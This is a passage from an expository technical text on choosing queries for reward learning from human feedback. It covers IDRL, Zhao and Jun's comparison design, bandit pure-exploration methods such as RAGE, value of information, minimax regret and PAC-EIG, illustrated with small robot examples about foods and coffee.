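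The order of responses worse than the best one matters when the policy doesn't always give the best response. A regularisation penalty usually keeps some probability on several responses, so the order of the worse ones affects the return. A system that generates a few responses and outputs the highest-scoring one may also have to choose between two worse responses because it never generated the best response.

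Zhao and Jun do not try to learn the exact size of every reward difference, however. They want the system to get the *sign* of every comparison right, meaning which response is better. This places them between the two aims: they care about all the comparisons, but only about the part of each that affects the ranking. If θ is the vector of true weights, the reward difference in comparison z is z·θ. Their design objective is

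choose λ to minimise the largest value of √(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |z·θ|

H is a version of the matrix A that also accounts for how informative each answer is under the Bradley-Terry model. The numerator measures the uncertainty about a reward difference, and the denominator is the size of that difference. G-optimal design uses only the uncertainty, so it can ask many questions about a comparison whose winner is already clear. Since the true weights are unknown, Zhao and Jun's algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights, drops the comparisons it has settled, and requires more precision on the rest.

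They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which asks the comparison with the largest value of

w(z) − |z·θ̂|

where θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights and w(z) is half the width of the confidence interval for the reward difference. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 in one comparison and 0.2 ± 0.5 in another. A rule based on width alone asks about the first. The greedy rule gives the first a score of −1 and the second a score of 0.3, so it asks about the second, whose sign is still in doubt.

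The greedy rule can need far fewer answers than a width-based rule. Zhao and Jun analyse a problem with d comparisons, each of which tests a separate feature. The reward difference is 1 in every comparison except one, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width-based rule needs about d/ε² answers to determine the sign of every difference, and the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 2,000 and 120. For the round-based algorithm, Zhao and Jun show that, ignoring logarithms, the main term in the number of answers is within a constant factor of a theoretical minimum. This factor grows with the largest reward difference and is about 19 when that difference is 5.

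Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on a dataset of human comparisons of chatbot responses from the AI company Anthropic. They kept a small language model fixed and learned only a linear reward on top of it. Over 50 runs, rewards learned with the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those learned with five alternatives, including random selection and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little. *Uncertainty sampling*, which selects the pair of responses with the smallest estimated difference in reward, started slowly but ended nearly as accurate as the greedy rule.

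A second test used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. This is closer to testing the policy, because picking the highest-scoring response is itself a simple policy. According to two larger reward models used as judges, the greedy rule led to better choices than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was relatively small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

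In a synthetic test of the round-based algorithm, Zhao and Jun's method again came first, settling more of the 100 comparisons than any other method. This is weaker evidence, because the algorithm is designed to increase something very close to that count.

Trying to learn the sign of every reward difference uses the most answers on the pairs that matter least to the policy. If two responses differ in reward by ε, finding the better one takes on the order of 1/ε² answers, but a policy that gives the worse one loses only ε. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.

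### Opening a wall

The food example can test the argument about reuse. Suppose somebody opens a wall in front of the pear after the person has finished answering questions. The robot gains a third route, which collects the cherry and the pear. The beliefs and the noise stay the same.

| Foods the person rated | Expected regret, original walls | Expected regret, wall opened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.85 |
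| Cherry and pear | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Apple and corn | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Apple, corn and pear | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| All four | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The robot that asked only about the apple and the corn now has four times as much regret as before. It knows nothing about the pear, so it takes the new route only when it expects both other foods to be bad. The robot that asked about all four foods loses much less from the change, so the argument about reuse is right to that extent.

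But among the robots that asked two questions, the one that chose them for the original routes still does better. The apple and the corn are still options, and the cherry is still on every route, so rating it is still useless. If the person is available after the wall opens, one rating of the pear lowers the regret to 0.09, bringing the total to three questions instead of four.

Other changes do more damage. If the new walls leave only a route with the cherry and a route with the pear, the robot that asked about the apple and the corn has an expected regret of 0.89, the same as if it had asked nothing. The robot that asked about the cherry and the pear has a regret of 0.04. The value of an accurate reward model therefore depends on how the environment might change and on whether anyone can still answer questions when it does.

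### Aiming at many environments

A policy-focused system could prepare for such changes by choosing questions that lead to good policies over a distribution of environments, which Lindner and colleagues suggest as future work. The more varied the environments, the closer this aim comes to learning the whole reward. The derivation below starts from Lindner and colleagues' formula for the variance of a return difference, but the extension to many environments is not theirs.

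Let v be the vector of differences between two candidate policies' visitation frequencies, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the belief about the rewards. The variance of the return difference is vᵀΣv. Averaging over environments and pairs of candidate policies gives

average variance = trace(Σ · M), where M is the average of vvᵀ

With one environment and two policies, M covers only the direction v. An error in the reward model doesn't change the return difference if it is at right angles to v. In the original food example, v is +1 for the apple, −1 for the corn and 0 for the cherry and the pear, so errors about those last two foods don't change the return difference.

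Each new environment can add a direction to those M covers. If there are n states and all policies make the same total number of discounted visits, M can cover at most n − 1 directions. The remaining direction adds the same constant to every reward, which doesn't change return differences. Once M covers all the others, any error except a constant changes the return difference in at least one environment. If M covers them evenly, the average variance is proportional to the expected squared error of the reward model, after removing any constant error, so minimising one also minimises the other.

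Suppose the robot may have to work in any of six houses, each offering a different pair of the four foods. Every food is on offer in three of the houses, so with independent beliefs, the variance averaged over the houses is exactly half the summed squared error, whichever foods the person has rated. The expected regret averaged over the six houses is 0.21 after ratings of the cherry and the pear, and 0.41 after ratings of the apple and the corn. Asking about the cherry and the pear is therefore better for the six houses overall, even though it wastes effort in the original house, which is one of the six. The expected regret there was 0.56 after ratings of the cherry and the pear, and 0.06 after ratings of the apple and the corn.

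Real environments are unlikely to cover the directions so evenly. If the pear is behind a wall in nine houses out of ten, M gives it little weight, and a policy-focused system is right to ask about it later. As answers rule out some of the candidate policies, directions that once mattered can also drop out of M. A system with a reward-focused criterion doesn't use these weights, so it keeps asking about rewards that no longer affect any choice. But the designer needs a reasonable sample of the environments in which the system will work to use the weights. Without one, the system has little basis for deciding which parts of the reward it can safely ignore.

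## The case for asking about the difference between candidate policies

A system that will work in a single environment can compute which parts of the reward it needs to learn if it has an accurate model of how its actions affect that environment. Lindner and colleagues use this idea in Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), a method of asking about the difference in return between policies that could each be the best.

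### Asking which policy is best

The most direct policy-focused criterion is information gain about which policy is best. The system asks the question q with the largest I(π*; q), where π* is the best policy under the true reward. In the food example, asking for a rating of the cherry has zero information gain because both routes collect it. Lindner and colleagues still reject this criterion for two reasons.

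The first problem is computational, because the system would need a probability for every possible policy. One of the test environments is a grid with 100 squares and five actions. A policy assigns one action to each square, so there are 5¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or nearly 10⁷⁰.

The second is that the criterion gives trivial differences the same weight as large ones. Suppose a robot can serve coffee in the kitchen or the study, in a red or a blue mug. The difference in value between the rooms is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference between the mugs is also Gaussian with mean 0, but its standard deviation is 0.01. Each of the four combinations has a 25% chance of being the best, so the identity of the best policy has an entropy of 2 bits. Finding out which room is better gains 1 bit, and so does finding out which mug is better. But guessing the room has an expected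 regret of 0.40, while guessing the mug has an expected regret of 0.004.

IDRL avoids the first problem by considering only a small set of candidate policies, and the second by measuring uncertainty about their returns.

### The algorithm

After each answer, the system goes through four steps:

1. It draws several reward functions from its current belief and finds the best policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
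2. It finds the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose return difference G(π₁) − G(π₂) has the highest entropy.
3. It asks the question with the largest information gain about that difference, I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); q).
4. It updates its belief about the rewards with the answer.

When the questions run out, the system trains a final policy on the mean rewards, as in other reward-learning methods.

In the coffee example, the second step picks two policies that differ in both the room and the mug. The variance of their return difference is 1² + 0.01² = 1.0001. An exact answer about the rooms would reduce this to 0.0001, while an exact answer about the mugs would only reduce it to 1, so the system asks about the rooms. The choice of pair is essential because information gain alone doesn't measure how much return depends on the answer. If the system had picked two policies that differed only in the mug,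 it would have asked about the mug.

### Finding the candidates by Thompson sampling

The first step is a form of *Thompson sampling*. The system draws one reward function from its belief and finds the policy with the highest return under that function. The probability of drawing a particular policy is therefore the probability that it is the best one, given the answers so far. Policies that do well only under implausible reward functions rarely become candidates.

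In their experiments with Gaussian beliefs, Lindner and colleagues normally draw five candidate policies after every answer. In the food example, each route has a 50% chance of being the best, so all five draws are the same route about 6% of the time. Every pair then has a return difference of zero, and no question can score above zero until the system draws again. This happens more often as one policy becomes more likely to be the best. If a policy has a 90% chance of being the best, all five draws produce it 59% of the time.

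Thompson sampling is better known as a way to choose which option to try next in *bandit problems*, where a learner repeatedly tries options with unknown payoffs. Li, Jamieson and Jain (2023), in *Optimal Exploration is no harder than Thompson Sampling*, point out that it is inefficient when the only goal is to identify the best option, because it tries the options that look best too often. In some problems, the number of trials it needs grows with the square of the optimal number. IDRL uses Thompson sampling only to find policies worth comparing and chooses its questions separately, so it doesn't have to ask about the option that looks best.

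Li and colleagues' remedy, *top-two sampling*, would also prevent identical candidates. The learner keeps drawing possible truths until it finds one under which its current favourite is not the best. If the favourite is the best in about a hundred draws in a row, the learner can be roughly 99% confident in it and has little reason to continue.

In IDRL, however, drawing each candidate policy requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. So Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing new candidates less often, or continuing to train the old ones on the new rewards instead of starting from scratch.

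### The Gaussian case

If the belief about the rewards is Gaussian, the system can calculate the second and third steps exactly. The return difference is D = vᵀr, where r is the vector of rewards in all states and v is again the difference between the two policies' visitation frequencies. D is also Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of the rewards, and its variance is vᵀΣv, as in the previous section.

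The entropy of a Gaussian quantity rises with its variance, so the most uncertain pair is the one with the largest vᵀΣv.

Now suppose the system asks a question whose answer is y = cᵀr + noise, where the vector c holds the question's weights and the noise has variance σ². The covariance between D and y is vᵀΣc, and the variance of y is cᵀΣc + σ². The standard formula for updating a Gaussian belief gives the variance of D after the answer:

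variance left = vᵀΣv − (vᵀΣc)² / (cᵀΣc + σ²)

The entropy falls by half the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new variances:

information gain = ½ ln(vᵀΣv / variance left)

The best question is therefore the one that leaves the least variance in the return difference D. The person's answer changes the mean of D but doesn't appear in the formula for its variance, so the system can calculate the remaining variance for each question without averaging over possible answers.

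The term vᵀΣc shows what makes a question useful, which is that its answer tends to vary with the return difference. The question doesn't have to concern a state that the two policies visit unequally often. Suppose the robot believes that people who like apples usually like pears, so that the two rewards have a correlation of 0.8. A rating of the pear then gains 0.15 nats about the difference between the apple route and the corn route, although neither route collects the pear. (A nat is the unit of information that results from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

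Lindner and colleagues express such relationships with a *Gaussian process*, a Gaussian belief about the rewards of all states. A function called a kernel specifies how strongly the rewards of any two states are related. In the grid experiments, the kernel encodes that objects of the same type have the same reward, so a rating of one applies to all of them.

### Scoring the food questions

The food example starts with a variance of 4 for the cherry and 1 for each of the other foods, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The two routes differ only in the apple and the corn, so the variance of the return difference is 1 + 1 = 2.

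A reward-focused criterion again starts with the cherry, which scores 1.42 nats, while every other food scores 0.80.

IDRL gives the cherry a score of zero, because v is zero there and the covariance vᵀΣc vanishes. The pear scores zero for the same reason. The answer about the apple has a covariance of 1 with the return difference and a variance of 1.25. It removes 1² / 1.25 = 0.8 of the variance, leaving 1.2:

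apple: ½ ln(2 / 1.2) = 0.26 nats

A rating of the corn then removes another 0.8, leaving 0.4:

corn, after the apple: ½ ln(1.2 / 0.4) = 0.55 nats

A second rating of the apple would add only 0.04 nats of information at this point, so the system moves on to the corn without needing a rule for switching.

Suppose the person can also say how much better the apple is than the corn, with the same noise as in a rating. This answer has a covariance of 2 with the return difference and a variance of 2.25. It removes 2² / 2.25 = 1.78, leaving 0.22:

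apple compared with corn: ½ ln(2 / 0.22) = 1.10 nats

The single comparison provides more information than the two ratings together, which provide 0.80 nats, because noise enters only once. It reduces the expected regret to 0.03, compared with 0.06 after both ratings. This advantage depends on the person stating the size of the difference, because a simple choice between the apple and the corn can convey at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

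### Learning a difference without learning both returns

A system could also learn the return of each candidate policy and subtract one from the other. Lindner and colleagues stress that this is a different aim from learning the difference directly, and the food example shows how much it can change the choice of question. The middle column below gives the information gain about both returns jointly. All scores are in nats and apply before the person has answered any questions.

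| Question | Whole reward | Both returns | Return difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Rate the pear | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate the apple | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Rate the whole apple route | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Compare the apple with the corn | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A system that chooses questions to learn both returns won't ask about the pear, since neither route collects it. But it still treats information about the cherry as useful, because the cherry is the most uncertain part of each return. If it can request a rating of a whole route, it will choose that over the comparison, even though the rating gives almost no information about which route is better. The cherry's value is so uncertain that the rating reveals little about the apple's.

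The advantage of estimating only the difference between two policies' returns can be much greater when the policies nearly always behave alike. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two policies differ only in two states, which the agent reaches with a probability of at most 3ε. The paper measures the difficulty of estimating a quantity by the variance that remains under the best possible way of collecting data. This variance is at least 1 for the separate returns and at most 15ε² for their difference, or 0.0015 when ε = 0.01. An agent that tries to learn both returns spends most of its effort on a state where the two policies do the same thing.

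Sometimes the best question is about behaviour that no good policy would choose. Xu, Honda and Sugiyama (2017), in *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits*, give an example with two features, whose true weights are 2 and 0.01. The first option has features (1, 0) and a value of 2, the second has features (1, 0.01) and a value of 2.0001, and the third has features (0, 1) and a value of 0.01. The values of the first two differ by 0.01 times the second weight, and asking about the third option measures that weight directly. This gives an estimate of the difference with a variance 40,000 times smaller than asking the same number of questions about the first two. IDRL can choose such questions because it scores any question on the list that the designer provides, including questions about states the candidates never visit.

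### From uncertainty to regret

Reducing uncertainty about return differences also limits the regret. Suppose the system has K candidates and finally chooses the one with the highest mean return. If no return difference between two candidates has a standard deviation above s, a standard result about the maximum of Gaussian quantities gives

expected regret ≤ s · √(2 ln K)

where the regret is relative to the best candidate. With only two candidates, the limit is 0.40s. This is a good reason to begin with the most uncertain pair, since that pair determines s. The limit says nothing about a better policy that is missing from the set.

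Information gain does not depend on how far ahead one policy already is, although this also affects regret. Suppose one return difference has a mean of 0 and another has a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the system had to choose now, its expected regret would be 0.40 in the first case and 0.008 in the second. But the two differences have the same entropy, and equally informative questions about them get the same score.

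Thompson sampling partly compensates for this. In the second case, the policy that looks worse has a 2.3% chance of being better, so five draws include both policies only 11% of the time. But when both appear, the system treats the comparison as though it were still uncertain which policy is better. Criteria that estimate an answer's effect on regret directly distinguish uncertain comparisons from nearly settled ones.

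### The neural-network version

Lindner and colleagues also designed an approximate version of IDRL for neural-network reward models that learn from comparisons of short clips. Their network has two layers of 64 units. They treat everything before the final layer as a function φ that turns an observation and an action into a list of features, and the final layer as a vector of weights θ, so the estimated reward is θᵀφ.

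The system first trains the whole network on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model and a penalty on large weights. It then holds the features fixed and calculates the uncertainty about θ alone. Bradley-Terry answers don't produce a Gaussian belief, so the system uses a *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the belief with a Gaussian centred on the fitted weights, with covariance H⁻¹. H measures how sharply the probability of θ falls away from its peak, and a sharper peak means less uncertainty.

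For a comparison of two clips, let z be the difference between their total features and p the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. The comparison adds the following to H:

p(1 − p) · zzᵀ

This is equivalent to measuring zᵀθ with a noise variance of 1/(p(1 − p)). The variance is 4 if the system considers the two answers equally likely and about 21 if it is 95% sure of the answer, so comparisons with a predictable outcome add much less information. The amount added doesn't depend on which clip the person prefers, so the system can rank the comparisons in advance, as in the exact Gaussian case. It chooses the ones that leave the smallest variance vᵀH⁻¹v, where v is now the difference between the total features that two candidate policies collect on average.

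Training new candidates from scratch would take too long, so the system keeps three of them and trains them alongside the main policy. At regular intervals, it draws three new weight vectors from the Gaussian and continues training each candidate on the reward function that one of the vectors defines. Lindner and colleagues updated the candidates 100 times, training each one for about 100,000 steps per update. The system then runs the candidates to estimate how often they visit different states. The clips in its questions come from the candidates' trajectories and the main policy's.

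These shortcuts weaken the reasoning behind the exact method. The system ignores uncertainty about the features, so it can be overconfident if the features the network has learned describe a situation badly. With three candidates, it has only three pairs to choose from. A candidate may also have too little time to adapt to its new reward function, and so not be the best policy under any reward function the system considers plausible. The questions may then help separate two policies that the system should already have ruled out.

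### The same problem in bandit theory

With linear answers and a fixed set of candidates, reward learning is a case of the *transductive linear bandit*, which Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*. A learner has a finite set of items z and a finite set of possible measurements x. Measuring x returns xᵀθ plus noise, where θ is unknown. The learner wants to find the item with the largest zᵀθ using as few measurements as possible. "Transductive" means that the measurements can differ from the items. In one of the paper's examples, a bartender lets a customer taste affordable whiskies to learn which expensive one to recommend.

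Lindner and colleagues show how the two problems correspond when the environment has finitely many states and actions. The unknown θ is the vector of rewards, each measurement is the vector of weights in a question, and each item is the vector of visitation frequencies of a candidate policy. Finding the best item then means finding the policy with the highest return.

Fiez and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of measurements. Let λ be the share of measurements spent on each x, let A(λ) = Σ λ(x) · xxᵀ, and let z* be the best item. If the learner must find the best item with a probability of at least 1 − δ whatever θ is, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the expected number of measurements is at least

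ln(1 / 2.4δ) · σ² · min over λ, max over z ≠ z*, of (z* − z)ᵀA(λ)⁻¹(z* − z) / ((z* − z)ᵀθ)²

The numerator is the variance of the estimated difference between z and the best item, without the factors for noise and the number of measurements. The denominator is the square of the true difference. This limit includes only comparisons with the best item, unlike the objective Zhao and Jun use to learn the sign of every comparison.

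Suppose the apple is really worth 0.5 more than the corn, and the robot must choose the right route with 95% probability. The logarithm is 2.12. If the robot divides its ratings equally between the apple and the corn, the numerator is 4, and the limit is 2.12 · 0.25 · 4 / 0.25, or about 8.5 ratings. Direct comparisons reduce the numerator to 1 and the limit to about 2.1 questions. If the apple were worth only 0.05 more, both limits would be a hundred times as high, although taking the wrong route would reduce the robot's reward by only 0.05.

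A learner that must guarantee finding the single best policy can therefore use most of its questions to separate policies of nearly equal value, which was the second objection to asking which policy is best. Fiez and colleagues note that their algorithm can stop early once it has found an item that is good enough.

### How RAGE and IDRL choose questions

That algorithm, RAGE (Randomized Adaptive Gap Elimination), works in rounds and keeps a list of items that could still be the best. In each round, it finds the allocation λ that minimises the largest variance among the estimated differences between remaining items. It then takes enough measurements to estimate all those differences to a set precision, and removes every item that is clearly worse than another. The required precision doubles each round. Doubling it would normally take four times as many measurements, but the learner has fewer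 items left to tell apart.

Adapting questions to earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. Fiez and colleagues construct a family of d-dimensional problems for which any allocation fixed in advance needs on the order of d/g measurements in the worst case, where g is a small number that sets the difficulty. The best allocation for each individual problem needs only about d + 1/g. With d = 50 and g = 0.01, that is 5,000 measurements versus 150, ignoring constants and logarithms.

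IDRL chooses questions in a similar way, but one at a time. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the system starts with almost no information about the weights, its covariance matrix for the weights is proportional to A⁻¹, where A is the sum of the questions' xxᵀ terms so far. The most uncertain pair is then the one with the largest vᵀA⁻¹v, the quantity RAGE is designed to keep small. RAGE finds an allocation that works for all the remaining pairs at once. IDRL picks the most uncertain pair and finds the best question for it, so it can miss a question that is slightly worse for that pair but helps with several others. But IDRL uses every past answer, while RAGE's estimates in each round use only that round's measurements.

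### Which guarantees carry over

The lower limit carries over because it applies to every method that is guaranteed to find the best policy under the stated conditions. Fiez and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, RAGE finds the best item with no more measurements than the lower limit, up to logarithmic factors and a term for rounding the allocation to whole numbers. That result depends on RAGE's own rules for allocating measurements and removing items, so Lindner and colleagues' finding that the formulas are alike doesn't establish how many questions IDRL needs.

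LinGapE, an earlier bandit algorithm by Xu and colleagues, is a closer match. It takes the item that currently looks best and the rival with the highest plausible advantage over it. It can then choose the measurement that most reduces uncertainty about their difference, the same rule as IDRL's third step. Xu and colleagues prove that when LinGapE stops, its answer is good enough with high probability. They could not prove a limit on the number of measurements for this greedy rule, although it did well in their experiments. Their limit applies to a variant that follows planned proportions for the measurements.

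A designer with a short list of policies could run RAGE and keep its guarantee. Even with all 10⁷⁰ policies in the grid, the limit on the number of questions would be manageable in principle, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. But RAGE has to examine every pair of policies, which is infeasible at that size. Some related algorithms avoid this. *A Fast Algorithm for the Real-Valued Combinatorial Pure Exploration of Multi-Armed Bandit* (2023) describes one that uses Thompson sampling and can handle a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. IDRL uses a small random set of policies, which makes the computation feasible but doesn't guarantee that the set contains the best policy.

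RAGE's guarantee also requires the expected answer to be a linear function of the rewards. Lindner and colleagues meet this condition for comparisons of two states by assuming that all rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the person prefers state a to state b with probability (1 + r(a) − r(b))/2. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, the expected answer is then exactly r(a) − r(b). The condition fails under the Bradley-Terry model, where tripling the difference from 1 to 3 raises the expected answer only from 0.46 to 0.91. Unequal noise also weakens the result. *Experimental Designs for Heteroskedastic Variance* (2023) describes RAGE as provably near-optimal when the noise has the same variance for every measurement, and proposes an algorithm for other cases that begins by estimating the variances.

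Another set of guarantees comes from *partial monitoring*, in which a learner acts repeatedly without seeing its rewards directly, but these guarantees don't carry over to IDRL. In *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020) choose actions that minimise the squared expected regret divided by the information gain. One of the measures of information they consider, *directed information gain*, is equivalent to IDRL's criterion. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains that the usual measure counts information about all the unknown parameters, regardless of which action is best. The guarantees that Kirschner and colleagues prove limit the total regret over all rounds. IDRL's criterion leaves regret out because IDRL can ask about bad behaviour without penalty and only its final policy matters.

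Finally, the correspondence with bandits assumes that the system knows the visitation frequencies. Narang and colleagues show that learning the differences between policies is not enough if the learner must also discover how the environment works. In their example with two rarely visited states, one policy does better in the first state and the other does better in the second. The learner must therefore find out how often it reaches each state, which takes at least on the order of 1/ε attempts, however easy the rewards are to learn. Their method learns how one reference policy behaves and then estimates how the others differ from it. IDRL can gather this information in a simulator without asking a person anything. But if it estimates the frequencies wrongly, the vector v will also be wrong, and the system may ask about a difference that does not exist.

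## Other criteria aimed at the policy

IDRL chooses questions based on how uncertain a difference in return is, without calculating how much the system would gain from the answer. Other policy-focused criteria are designed to estimate that gain or to limit the harm from a wrong choice.

### The value of an answer

A system can score a question by how much it expects the answer to improve its final policy. This score is the *expected value of information*:

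value(q) = E[highest mean return after the answer to q] − highest mean return now

Each maximum is over all the policies the system could choose. No question changes the return of the truly best policy, so a question's value equals the expected reduction in regret. In the food example, a rating of the apple has a value of 0.36 and a rating of the cherry has a value of 0.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this criterion to a model of prenatal testing. Two tests can detect Down's syndrome, but both raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how the patient weighs the possible outcomes. The model has more than 70 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. The system starts with a distribution over preferences, which designers can estimate from earlier patients. It asks the question with the highest value,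 and stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a threshold.

In each question, the patient chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the patient's utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most valuable p is always one at which two strategies are equally good. The system therefore needs to consider only a finite number of gambles, all with a p at which its recommendation could change.

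### Where value and information disagree

Suppose the return difference between two policies is Gaussian, with a mean of m ≥ 0 and a standard deviation of s. An exact answer about the difference is worth

value = s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian quantity is below x.

Suppose the difference in return between policies A and B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Learning the exact difference before choosing between them would raise the expected return by 0.40. Suppose also that A is ahead of a third policy, C, by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. That difference has one more bit of entropy, but learning it would raise the expected return by only 0.0000001, because C is almost certainly worse. If all three were candidates, IDRL would still ask about a pair that includes C.

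Thompson sampling usually prevents this by keeping C out of the candidate set. C has at most a 3 in 10 million chance of being the best policy, so five fresh draws would include it less than once in about 700,000 rounds. The protection is weaker in the neural-network version of IDRL, because its candidate policies may not yet reflect the latest answers.

With only two policies, Gaussian beliefs and Gaussian noise, ranking questions by value gives the same order as ranking them by information gain. The value of an inexact answer follows the formula above, with s² replaced by the variance that the answer removes, and both value and information gain rise with that variance. The two criteria disagree only when the system must choose which difference to ask about.

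Value of information is also much harder to calculate. As Bajgar and colleagues explain, the system has to go through the possible reward functions and answers, update its belief for each answer, find the best policy for the new belief and work out that policy's regret. In reinforcement learning, this means solving a new planning problem for every possible answer to every question. With a fixed list of candidate policies, the system would only have to compare their mean returns, but it would ignore any improvement from a policy outside the list.

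### When no single answer changes the decision

A system that looks only one question ahead can also stop too early. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that such a system never tries to reduce its uncertainty if no single answer can change the decision.

Suppose a robot knows a route worth 3.2. Another route collects an apple and a pear, each worth either 0 or 2 with equal probability, so it is worth 2 on average. If the robot learns that the apple is worth 2, the average rises to 3, which is still below 3.2. The same is true of the pear, so each question has a value of zero on its own. But there is a 25% chance that both foods are good, which would make the new route worth 4, or 0.8 more than the known route. Asking about both would therefore gain 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2 on average.

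Information gain doesn't have this problem here. An exact answer about the apple lowers the entropy of the return difference from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, so a system that uses IDRL's criterion would ask about it. Under the stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues, a system with a threshold of 0.1 would also continue asking, because the expected loss is 0.2, but the value of information would give it no reason to prefer any question.

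Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole conversation. At each point, the system either makes its decision or pays a cost c(q) to ask another question:

V(belief) = max{highest mean return now, max over q of [γ · E[V(belief after the answer)] − c(q)]}

This is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's preferences, which the questions reveal but do not change.

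If each question carries a penalty of 0.05 and there is no discounting, the robot should ask about the apple, and ask about the pear only if the apple is good. It asks 1.5 questions on average, so the average penalty is 0.075 and the net gain is 0.125. Finding such a plan is much harder in realistic problems, where preferences vary continuously. Boutilier therefore approximates V in advance, so the system can choose questions quickly during the conversation.

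### Change without improvement

Daniel and colleagues proposed *expected policy divergence* in 2015. It scores a question by how much the answer is expected to change the policy. It rightly gives a score of zero to a question that can't affect the policy, but a large change in the policy may improve it only slightly or not at all.

In the earlier coffee robot example, an exact answer about the mug would change the robot's choice of mug half the time, and an exact answer about the room would change its choice of room just as often. A criterion that counts these changes equally gives both questions the same score, although the room matters far more.

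Like the value of information, this criterion can stall if the system always follows the policy with the highest mean return. No single answer about the apple or the pear changes the robot's route, so neither question scores above zero. Lindner and colleagues add the practical objections that the original method works only with ratings of whole trajectories and that its score takes a lot of computation.

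### Guarding against large losses

A system can choose questions without assigning probabilities to reward functions. It keeps the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far and calculates each policy's largest possible regret under any of them. The *minimax regret* policy is the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compare several procedures that try to reduce this minimum with as few questions as possible.

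Suppose an apple is worth between 0 and 4 and corn between 1 and 2. Choosing the apple could lose up to 2 and choosing the corn up to 3, so the system would choose the apple. It then asks whether the apple is worth more than 2. If the answer is yes, the apple is at least as good as the corn and the worst-case regret is zero. If the answer is no, the system switches to the corn and could lose at most 1. It can stop asking questions as soon as the worst-case regret is acceptable, and the guarantee doesn't depend on a prior.

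The disadvantage is that an implausible reward function has as much influence as a likely one. The method also needs answers that rule out some reward functions completely. In the Bradley-Terry model, every reward function gives every answer some probability, so no answer would shrink the set.

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues used *maximum regret* to choose comparisons. Their method finds two policies, each the best under some plausible reward function, that would do badly if the other's reward function were true. The person then compares the two. In the food example this leads to the right question, because the apple route and the corn route are the only possible choices and the cherry they share cancels out. But, as Lindner and colleagues note, the method can only compare potentially optimal policies. It therefore can't use informative questions about bad behaviour.

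In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing where a person should demonstrate an action. For each starting state, the system calculates a *value-at-risk*, such as the level of regret that its current policy has a 90% chance of not exceeding. It asks for a demonstration in the state where this level is highest.

Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which this rule picks the wrong state for a demonstration. In the first of two states, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action gives 10, the other gives −10, and the episode ends. The system doesn't know which action is which in either state. With γ = 0.9, two wrong guesses from the first state earn 4 + 0.9 · 20 = 22 less than the best policy, while a wrong guess from the second state earns 20 less. The rule therefore picks the first state.

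If episodes are equally likely to start in either state, the expected regret is initially 10.5. Learning the better action in the first state lowers it to 9.5, and learning the better action in the second state lowers it to 1. Most of the regret from starting in the first state comes from the robot's choice in the second. Bajgar and colleagues still consider value-at-risk a strong option, and suggest correcting this flaw by measuring how much the policy loses at each state separately.

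### PAC-EIG

They take that approach in their own policy-focused criterion, PAC-EIG. EIG stands for expected information gain, and PAC for *probably approximately correct*, which here means that regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A question is a starting state from which the person demonstrates what to do.

Bajgar and colleagues show that the simplest version of this idea, measuring information gain about the policy's total regret, can give a useful question a score of zero. Suppose one action has a return of 0, while two others have returns of +50 and −100, but the system doesn't know which of those two is which. It takes the safe action, since each of the others is worth −25 on average. Its regret is certain to be 50, so every question has an information gain of zero, even though an answer could improve the return by 50.

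PAC-EIG instead compares the policy's action with each alternative. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then acting in the best possible way. The *immediate regret* of policy π relative to action a is

R(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}

In the example, the safe action has an immediate regret of either 50 or 0 relative to each risky action, so the system can gain information by finding out which.

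To make the calculation practical, PAC-EIG replaces each immediate regret with one of three labels:

| Label | Immediate regret |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| Approximately correct | More than 0 but less than (1 − γ)ε |
| Not correct | (1 − γ)ε or more |

If the policy loses less than (1 − γ)ε at every step, its discounted losses add up to less than ε. The score of a starting state is the information that a demonstration from there would provide about the labels of all states and actions:

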